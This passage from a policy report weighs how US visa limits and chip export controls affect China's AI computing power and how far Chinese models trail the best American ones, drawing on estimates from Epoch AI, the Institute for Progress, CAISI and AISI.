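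The $100,000 fee is trivial for the best-known laboratories, since Kraus reports pay packages above $100 million for top AI researchers. But a university that pays a junior researcher $70,000 a year would owe more than a year's salary, and a small start-up might have to give up the hire. The fee would harm laboratories later, because they recruit from universities. Many of the Chinese researchers whom Carnegie followed had moved from universities to laboratories.

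The fee could even help large AI companies. Employers file hundreds of thousands of registrations a year for 85,000 new visas, and the government has chosen among them by lottery. If the fee deterred employers who wanted cheaper staff, these companies' candidates would have a better chance of being selected. Kraus accepts that the fee may favour high earners but notes that it has loopholes and faces court challenges.

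A separate proposal would give better odds to applicants in higher wage tiers for their occupation. Because the rule compares each applicant's pay with that of others in the same job, a well-paid event planner could outrank a young AI engineer. The Institute for Progress calculated that the median salary of successful applicants would rise by only 3 per cent.

The effect of the fee on AI research is difficult to measure because the administration changed so much else in the same year. It proposed limiting student visas to four years, which is shorter than most doctorates. In a survey cited by Kraus, 18 per cent of international students who planned to take a doctorate and stay said they would definitely not have come under such a rule, and another 31 per cent said they probably would not. People tend to exaggerate when they answer hypothetical questions, however, and early government figures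 for 2025 showed that student enrolment fell less than some observers had predicted.

### The security case for exclusion

Supporters of tighter limits can point to a real problem. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026) describes how China has obtained American technology through hacking, through telecommunications networks and by recruiting people with specialised knowledge under the Thousand Talents programme and similar schemes. AI developers are attractive targets because many are young companies with little experience of sophisticated espionage, and their business depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology.

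In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer who had worked at Google, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the systems Google uses to train its models. Barring Chinese nationals from that work would have stopped him, but it would also have excluded every other Chinese engineer at Google. Much closer monitoring of file transfers might also have stopped him.

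Most know-how leaves lawfully, when people change jobs. A researcher who has watched three training runs fail can save the next employer months of work without taking any documents. Vetting does little to stop this, because the researcher may be honest. Excluding foreign researchers does prevent it, which is the best argument for exclusion.

In the Carnegie figures, at most 13 of 100 leading Chinese researchers had left American institutions after six years, and some of those may have gone to countries other than China. A government that had excluded all 100 in 2019 would have prevented those 13 from taking home what they learned, but it would also have lost six years of work from the other 87 and made many of them available to Chinese employers. Exclusion would make sense only if each person who went back helped China more than about seven who stayed helped the United States. That is hard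 to believe of a whole nationality but conceivable for one or two people with unusual access, which supports strict controls on a few roles.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is a useful test of how much China depends on returning researchers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote the company's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had gone back to China. Kraus, citing Hoover's research, writes that DeepSeek's core contributors were comparable to researchers at OpenAI by some citation measures.

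Supporters of exclusion can fairly say that the quarter of DeepSeek's staff with American experience may have contributed more than their share. Supporters of immigration can reply that the United States trained these people and then let them go. Either way, most of DeepSeek's staff came from an education system that American visa policy doesn't affect. Kraus also argues that China is already so close behind that it can gain only a limited amount by copying. That may be true of published methods, but it is less convincing for secrets about a new generation of models, where a few months' warning could be valuable.

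Excluding foreign researchers also leaves open the other routes in Lohn's testimony, because hacking a company or collecting its model's answers as a customer doesn't require a visa or a job there.

### When chip controls and travel rules restrict people

The chip controls of October 2022 restricted Americans' work for Chinese chip plants, rather than foreigners' work in American laboratories. BIS required a licence for any "US person", meaning a citizen, a permanent resident or anyone in the United States, who helped a plant in China develop or make advanced chips. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies, most of whom had worked in Silicon Valley before moving there. Within days of the controls, the Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

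This rule took almost no talent from American AI developers, because the people it covered were not working for them. Some may have returned to American companies. Toolmakers lost more, since they could no longer send their American engineers to install and repair machines at the affected plants. Chinese companies lost managers and technicians with decades of experience, but they could look for replacements from Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, whom the rule didn't cover, and an executive could in principle keep the job by giving up American citizenship. The rule harms the United States less than the other restrictions on people do, because it withdraws American know-how from the rival without sending any researchers away. It would be hard to copy for AI models, since Chinese AI developers don't depend on American managers in the same way.

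Chip controls may also influence where researchers want to work. Someone who needs tens of thousands of processors for an experiment has a reason to prefer an American employer as long as Chinese laboratories are short of chips. Visa limits reduce this advantage by turning such researchers away.

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had also told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers in China to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the US government might detain an executive and use the case in negotiations. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe the trip afterwards.

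China's limits on AI researchers leaving the country make it harder for American companies to recruit from Chinese laboratories, and they help Beijing keep its researchers' knowledge in China. They also cut those researchers off from conferences and informal conversations where people learn which ideas are working. A Chinese scientist in California who is considering a job in Beijing may wonder whether the authorities would let them leave again, and that doubt somewhat helps the United States keep the researchers it already has.

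## How much computing power have chip controls denied China?

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned or rented computing power equal to about three million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If they had received a fifth to a quarter of the world's AI chips, close to their old share of Nvidia's sales, they would have had the equivalent of four to five million. On that assumption, the controls deprived them of between a quarter and two-fifths of the computing power they would otherwise have had. The true loss could be much smaller, because nobody knows how many chips they would have bought. The shortage has grown in 2026, but Beijing caused part of it by keeping out chips that Washington was willing to let companies sell.

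### Counting computing power instead of chips

Counting chips can give a badly misleading picture of computing power because some chips are much faster than others. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 296 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368, so it takes almost seven H20s to match one H100. Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's speed by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which attempts a full count, estimates that China bought 1.5 million H20s, which make up three-quarters of the AI chips that Chinese companies bought legally from American firms but less than half of those chips' computing power.

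TPP is an imperfect measure because it leaves out memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can answer users' requests. The H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk thinks it may be better than an H100 for that work. TPP also counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one. Nvidia's B300 does three times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones, so its rating is 50 per cent higher if developers can use the 4-bit mode. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025) found no evidence that any developer was yet using that mode for training at scale.

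Chinese chips also tend to perform below their ratings. Huawei's Ascend 910C is rated at about 76 per cent of the H100's processing power, but McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it performed only 60 per cent as well.

### The stock at the end of 2025

ChinaTalk estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A newer estimate of smuggling raises the total to about three million. It comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware.

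| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports (ChinaTalk) | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Chipmakers' sales |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Court cases, reports on the black market |
| Chinese-designed chips (ChinaTalk) | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports, estimates of shipments |
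| Chips rented abroad (ChinaTalk) | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Known projects, plus an allowance for unknown ones |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies. It also shows that the first controls restricted little. After October 2022, Nvidia sold China the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Chinese companies bought about 116,000 of them before BIS restricted the H800 too a year later, and those chips still provide a quarter of the computing power China has imported legally.

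Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted to China, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of them. Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting about $2.5 billion of hardware, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. About 111,000 more appear to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch discounted doubtful allegations, assumed that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, and estimated that 530,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in total.

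For its second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers on the Chinese black market by a plausible volume for each, which gave 700,000. It then combined the two estimates to get the 660,000 in the table. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both depend on guesses. Epoch based its detection rate partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it accepts that the true rate could be between 10 and 80 per cent.

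Customs records offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Nanos and colleagues claim a far larger amount, 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled chips. Based on the power that Nvidia's servers draw, that is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all H200s and about two million if they were all B200s. Epoch's range includes only the 1.2 million figure.

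### Chips rented abroad

Rental is the least well understood part of the total and probably the largest. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is the sum of the rental arrangements that journalists and companies have disclosed. For the upper figure, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022 and subtracted those that belong to China, to companies that don't rent out chips, or to American frontier laboratories, which left about nine million that anyone could rent. King thinks the true number is closer to the lower figure because Chinese companies are far from the only customers.

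The Carnegie Endowment reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for the use of 15,000 B200 chips. These are equivalent to roughly 37,500 H100s. Chinese companies seem able to use such chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts that they can, because data takes too long to travel. That delay matters when a single run is split between distant sites, but a developer in Beijing can put the whole run in one data centre in Malaysia and wait for the result. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest models in Southeast Asia.

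BIS restricted this route in two steps in 2026. Its guidance of 31 May on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries may not have denied Chinese companies much computing power, since in December 2025 McGuire had found no evidence that any of them owned and ran a large AI cluster outside China. They preferred to rent, which the guidance still allowed.

If the November rule on remote access ended all the large leases, China could lose up to a third of its computing power, about as much as all the earlier controls appear to have denied it. Tencent's lease, for example, is about fifty times the size that triggers a licence requirement. But small rentals remain legal, and Carnegie says many customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years. ChinaTalk's and King's estimates both predate the rule.

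### How far the estimates can be trusted

ChinaTalk published a second estimate, based on the computing power Chinese developers would need to train and serve their models. It also came to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, although the two analysts compared results only after finishing. Both admit to much guesswork, so the close match is partly luck.

A Chinese official said in a speech, cited by a reader of the first article, that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). That equals about 800,000 H100-equivalents if he was counting 8-bit operations, or 1.6 million if he was counting 16-bit ones, which take twice as long. The higher figure is not far below the roughly two million that the table shows Chinese companies owning, and an official count might well omit smuggled chips.

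According to Epoch AI's customs database, about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips China makes itself, and 72 per cent in the United States. This is consistent with an estimate of two million H100-equivalents in China, which would be 10 per cent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. The share located in China is therefore fairly well established, but it is less clear how much computing power China rents abroad.

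### What China would have had without controls

China accounted for 26 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If Chinese companies had received a slightly smaller share of the 20 million H100-equivalents, between 20 and 25 per cent, they would have had four to five million, which is one to two million more than the table shows. At 15 per cent they would have had three million, the same as in the table, so the controls would not have reduced their total.

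The lower share could be right. In late 2025, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. McGuire attributes the difference mainly to China's lack of chips, but money must also play a part. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they could hardly have matched American spending even if they had been free to buy chips.

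Controls also make the same computing power more expensive and less reliable. Smuggled chips can cost 50% more than the official price, or even twice as much, and Nvidia won't service them. Chinese developers who rent chips can lose access to them whenever BIS changes a rule.

### Why Chinese factories make so little

Huawei designed nearly four-fifths of the 904,000 H100-equivalents of Chinese chips in the table, but Chinese factories didn't necessarily make them. Taiwan's TSMC made nearly three million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US controls. An Ascend 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two, so all the Huawei chips that ChinaTalk counts would have needed only about 1.9 million dies. As of October 2025, every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to the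 Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

Huawei relied on TSMC partly because export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuit patterns on silicon. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, therefore uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and causes more errors. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Epoch expects TSMC to keep that advantage until at least 2030.

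SMIC also discards more of the dies it makes. In the reports that the Institute for Progress cites, the yield, or share of dies that work, was 5 to 20 per cent for Huawei's AI chips, compared with 60 to 80 per cent for Nvidia's. Yield falls quickly as dies get bigger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a fatal defect. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. If a die of 665 square millimetres, the size in the 910C, has a yield of 12.5 per cent, a die of 400 square millimetres has a yield of about 29 per cent in this model. In 2026 Huawei moved to dies of roughly 400 square millimetres for the Ascend 950, which probably gives it many more working chips from each wafer, but each 950 is slower than a 910C.

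The tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside an AI chip's processor. Before the United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. China's own manufacturers, mainly CXMT, can supply enough HBM for about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips. A year earlier, the Institute for Progress had forecast enough for 275,000, so estimates of China's domestic HBM supply have changed little.

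SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is much more optimistic about SMIC than the Institute for Progress is. It conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that Huawei could get millions of dies from at most 20,000 wafers a month. Both could be roughly right about how many chips Huawei will finish, because a processor die is of little use without memory. In 2026 Huawei has responded by fitting half of its chips with slower memory that CXMT makes in quantity. These chips suit the first stage of answering a request, when the model reads the prompt, but are worse at the second, when it writes the reply.

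### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's 2026 chips will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's. That is less than 4 per cent, and the top of Epoch's range is 6 per cent. More than two-fifths of that Huawei total depends on stockpiled or smuggled memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

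Earlier forecasts of how many AI chips Huawei would make were too low. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 that year. McGuire assumed 800,000, twice the highest public estimate, as a deliberately extreme case, but that is now Epoch's central estimate. McGuire's conclusion hardly changes, because even with 800,000 chips Huawei made only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. The extra chips are also weak evidence of progress at SMIC, since Huawei was still using up foreign dies and memory.

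Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 must therefore hold over 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than all the Chinese-designed chips that ChinaTalk counted up to the end of 2025.

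### The scenarios for 2026

The Institute for Progress, which favours strict controls, calculated how much new computing power the United States and China would each get in 2026. The simplest version, from October 2025, assumes no chip exports to China and no smuggling. American companies would make chips equivalent to 6.89 million B300s, and buyers in the United States would get three-quarters of that, or 5.17 million. China would make the equivalent of 167,000, so the United States would get 31 times as much new computing power as China.

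China's own output is so small that even modest smuggling would considerably reduce the American advantage. If smugglers diverted 4 per cent of American production to China, it would gain about 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than its own factories produce, and the advantage would fall below 12 times.

In December the institute replaced the single figure of 31 with a range of 21 to 49. The lower figure uses American chips' 8-bit speed, and the higher one assumes that developers fully exploit the faster 4-bit mode, which the H200 lacks. The institute assumed that Huawei's chips lack it too, but Epoch's figures for the Ascend 950 show that it runs twice as fast in 4-bit mode as in 8-bit. The institute also estimated that unlimited H200 sales would reduce the American advantage to between 4 times and 1.3 times (the paper's summary gives 1.2) on the 8-bit measure, and to between 6.7 and 2.1 times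 on the 4-bit measure. The results depend mostly on how many chips China wants. For the high end of demand, the institute also assumed that the Chinese government pays up to $15 billion in subsidies and that Nvidia makes H200s for China with capacity it would otherwise use for American customers.

These scenarios show the most that exports could do. The actual rules are much tighter, capping exports of a chip at half of its American sales. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* quotes an estimate of about two million for American sales of the H200, which fits the conclusion of Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could allow exports of up to one million. A million H200s have about the same TPP as 264,000 B300s, and in the October calculation they would cut the advantage from 31 times to about 12.

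Newer, higher estimates of Chinese output lower the starting figure. That figure assumes the whole of China produces 167,000 B300-equivalents, or about 630,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch now expects 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei alone. If other Chinese designers add half as much as Huawei, as the investment firm Bernstein estimated for 2025, the American advantage without exports or smuggling is about 15 times. American output has probably also exceeded the forecast. If Nvidia makes about 62 per cent of American AI computing power, as the institute's revenue figures imply, Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's output raises the advantage to about 21 times.

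These ratios cover only one year's new chips. The total stock changes more slowly, and Epoch's customs data show that the United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022. Rental narrows that gap, because a Chinese company that leases chips in Virginia or Johor gains computing power that would otherwise count toward the American total.

### What became of the H200

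Very few H200s reached China in the months after Washington agreed to their sale, and exports were still "minimal" in July 2026, according to an official statement. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October would amount to fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, adding about 3 per cent to China's stock at the end of 2025. The chips held up in Hong Kong would add six times as much.

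American limits would have allowed China to buy many more chips. King reports that licences were capped at 75,000 chips per customer, so the ten approved buyers could have bought up to 750,000. Those chips would have provided 85 per cent as much computing power as Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The Institute for Progress, cited by the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that without any limits China would probably have bought more than two million chips over a year.

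Few American analysts expected Beijing to restrict purchases of American chips for so long. Chinese regulators had already told companies not to buy the H20, and McGuire said this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. The Institute for Progress thought such restrictions would be short-lived and Chinese companies would buy the H200 in large numbers because China had nothing as good. The companies do seem to want it, since they placed orders and sought licences, but Beijing has been willing to leave them short of chips.

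The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes the debate in China over importing advanced chips. Supporters argue that China will fall badly behind without the best available processors, and even official media acknowledge a shortage of high-end chips. Opponents argue that every imported chip reduces the pressure to make Chinese ones work. Beijing's policy so far looks like a compromise, with a few imports going to the companies that need them most while Huawei keeps most of the market.

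This makes it harder to say how much computing power American controls have denied China in 2026. Washington still withholds Nvidia's newest chips, which would add the most computing power. But Beijing itself has denied Chinese companies the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Phillips-Robins and Tan argue in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) that the United States should limit the total computing power it sells instead of trying to keep each chip a generation behind. Their approach fits the evidence better than the limit of 21,000 TPP per chip, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by connecting more of them.

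### Have the controls sped up China's chip industry?

The Internet Governance Project and other critics expect the controls to speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. This is hard to test because China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before the October 2022 controls. It set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Huawei released CANN, the software that runs its AI chips, in 2018.

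Investment grew faster after the controls. The national fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in its second in 2019 (47 per cent more), and 344 billion in its third in 2024 (69 per cent more). This is consistent with the critics' claim, but three rounds of one fund can't prove it. The United States was also already putting pressure on Chinese technology companies in 2019, when it added Huawei to the Entity List.

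Output has grown much more. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that Huawei made about 200,000 AI chips in 2024, when China legally imported roughly a million from Nvidia. The 1.5 million expected for 2026 would be more than seven times Huawei's 2024 output. CXMT is expanding HBM production even faster, from about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a forecast 30,000 a year later and 100,000 in 2028. It began expanding after the United States cut off foreign HBM, which left Chinese chip designers with no other lawful supplier. This is the best evidence that a control has sped up a Chinese industry, though a worldwide memory shortage would have encouraged CXMT to expand anyway.

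Software may be another example. Nvidia's programming tools are good partly because leading developers have spent years finding their faults. Epoch suggests that Chinese developers could now do the same for Huawei's tools, since they can't get enough Nvidia chips and have a strong incentive to get more out of the chips they have. The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing would make them work with Huawei regardless of which chips the United States sold, and that better software won't help much if Huawei can't produce enough chips to run it.

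The critics' argument applies to controls on finished chips, while controls on tools and foreign factories have the opposite effect. Before the United States intervened, Huawei could order chips from TSMC like any other customer. The three million dies it got from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 by evading the controls give some idea of what it could have bought openly. Without the controls, SMIC could also have bought extreme ultraviolet machines, and Huawei would almost certainly be producing more and better chips than it does now, although fewer of them would be manufactured in China. The controls have raised China's self-sufficiency in AI chips partly by reducing the total number it can get.

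The balance could change by 2030 if the ban on chip sales has sped up China's own chip production. In Epoch's optimistic scenario, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, compared with about one million in 2028 from Chinese memory alone. At that rate of growth, reaching each level of output a year sooner would give China several million extra H100-equivalents, more than the one to two million that the controls appear to have denied it by the end of 2025. Even so, Huawei's 2030 output in that scenario would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Nobody has shown that the ban has sped up China's production by a year, and the restrictions on chipmaking tools may well have delayed it by more than that.

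## Have chip controls made Chinese models weaker?

Chip controls have probably made Chinese models weaker, but the effect up to the end of 2025 looks small, perhaps one to three months of extra delay. In 2026 the best Chinese models reached a given level of ability roughly four to eight months after the best American ones. Chinese developers might well have trailed even with free access to chips, so the controls may explain only part of that gap.

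### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, from January to late May 2026. It had earlier put the average gap at three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

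These two figures don't show that Chinese developers lost a month, because Epoch compares open-weight models with closed ones regardless of country. Chinese companies lead the open-weight group now, but in 2023 Meta's Llama 2 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's first Qwen models, so the earlier average partly reflects American models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of two government institutes that have tested individual Chinese models, measures how well models can hack computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks in subjects such as cryptography and reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older. In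 a simulated attack on a company's network, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests a wider range of subjects and tends to find longer lags. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

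Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises two newer measurements of the gap. In September, open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. In October, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking.

| Who measured it | What it covers | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Many public benchmarks | Best open-weight model on each day | 4 months |
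| CAISI, April 2026 | Five subjects, some tests private | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | Best open-weight models | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

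The lag of Chinese models has no clear trend over the year. The lag AISI measured in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch's October figure is near the top of AISI's new range, but the two organisations use different tests. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, and blamed chip controls, immature Chinese chip software and an American crackdown on distillation.

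Bloomberg Intelligence reached the opposite conclusion using a different measure. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports its October finding that the top Chinese model trailed by only 3 per cent on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. But a percentage gap in scores shrinks automatically as both scores approach 100, and DeepSeek's model still made about 14 per cent more mistakes than Anthropic's. LiveBench is also only one test, and just three of its top 15 models were Chinese.

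### Why the measurements disagree

Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag depends on a generous rule. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of them. If Epoch instead requires the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the estimated lag is six months.

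The 8-point gap corresponds to an even longer lag. Epoch compares it to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Leading models also improve in steps, so any lag measured in months is imprecise. In April 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. It beat the American model GPT-5 (150.0), released more than eight months earlier in August 2025, but trailed another American model, Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released five months earlier in November 2025.

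The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI agreed that it was close on mathematics, where it scored 96 or 97 per cent on all three tests. However, those tests are now too easy to separate the best models. The differences were large on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language.

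Developers can train their models towards public tests, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months would give CAISI's estimate of eight. The article also notes that outside companies hosting Chinese models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. That is unlikely to explain CAISI's result for V4 Pro, since CAISI ran the model on servers it rented and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

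CAISI combines the results of its tests using a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It then finds the values that best fit the results. On its published scale, a model's odds of success rise tenfold for every 400 points of ability. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so on a task where GPT-5.5 has an even chance, the method gives V4 Pro about a 7 per cent chance. A lag of eight months can therefore mean a large difference on hard tasks.

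CAISI may be biased too, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. Lutnick cited its results as proof that "American AI dominates" in NIST's September 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Still, CAISI says it chose its overall set of tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and measurements from outside the US government also show Chinese models months behind. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have shown this consistently for a year, while commentators keep describing China as catching up. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a developer that stays six months behind keeps matching its rivals' older models.

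### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly reported that it was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the best American models.

The main test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The final stage is making the target run any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 reached it for none of the flaws, while the best American models reached it for an average of 20.

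The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 computers, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven of ten. All three would have scored the same on a benchmark that measured only whether a model could ever complete the attack.

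The agencies called their assessment preliminary. The way Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run, so its overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. They tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, which is the right way to compare what each developer can build, but American customers get a more restricted product. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it.

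Even a precisely measured gap in hacking ability would be weak evidence about the effect of chip controls, because that ability also depends on suitable training tasks and people who understand computer security. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness, but the joint assessment did not test that explanation.

### What the lag would have been without controls

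Without the controls, Chinese developers might have been closer to the frontier, or ahead, so a small lag doesn't show that the controls failed. The controls also took time to have any effect. DeepSeek trained V3, its breakthrough model of December 2024, on H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. Chinese companies then bought H20s, smuggled better chips and rented others abroad. A model released in 2025 could therefore depend heavily on chips that the controls had not yet blocked.

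Chinese models were already behind before the first broad chip controls in October 2022, so a continuing lag doesn't show that the controls worked. OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020. In August 2022, Zhipu and Tsinghua University released GLM-130B, which its developers said outperformed GPT-3 on English-language tests. That example suggests a lag of about two years, but it relies on the developers' own claim, and other Chinese companies had announced very large models sooner. Epoch's index can't provide a better baseline because it measures the lag only from January 2023.

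If Chinese models really were further behind in 2022, the gap has narrowed while the controls have been in force. But American companies have since published strong open-weight models that others can study, and many more Chinese companies have started building large models. Either change could have narrowed the gap even if the controls slowed Chinese progress.

A rough calculation gives an estimate of how far the missing chips could have set Chinese models back. Suppose a model's ability depends on effective computing power, meaning the physical amount multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If the leader has R times as much as its rival, and effective computing power grows by a factor of G each year, the rival is ln R / ln G years behind. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage in computing power at about 16 times. Assuming equally efficient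 methods and tenfold growth a year, China would be 14 months behind. With an advantage of seven times, which is closer to Epoch's customs data, it would be 10 months behind. The same article reports an actual lag of six and a half months.

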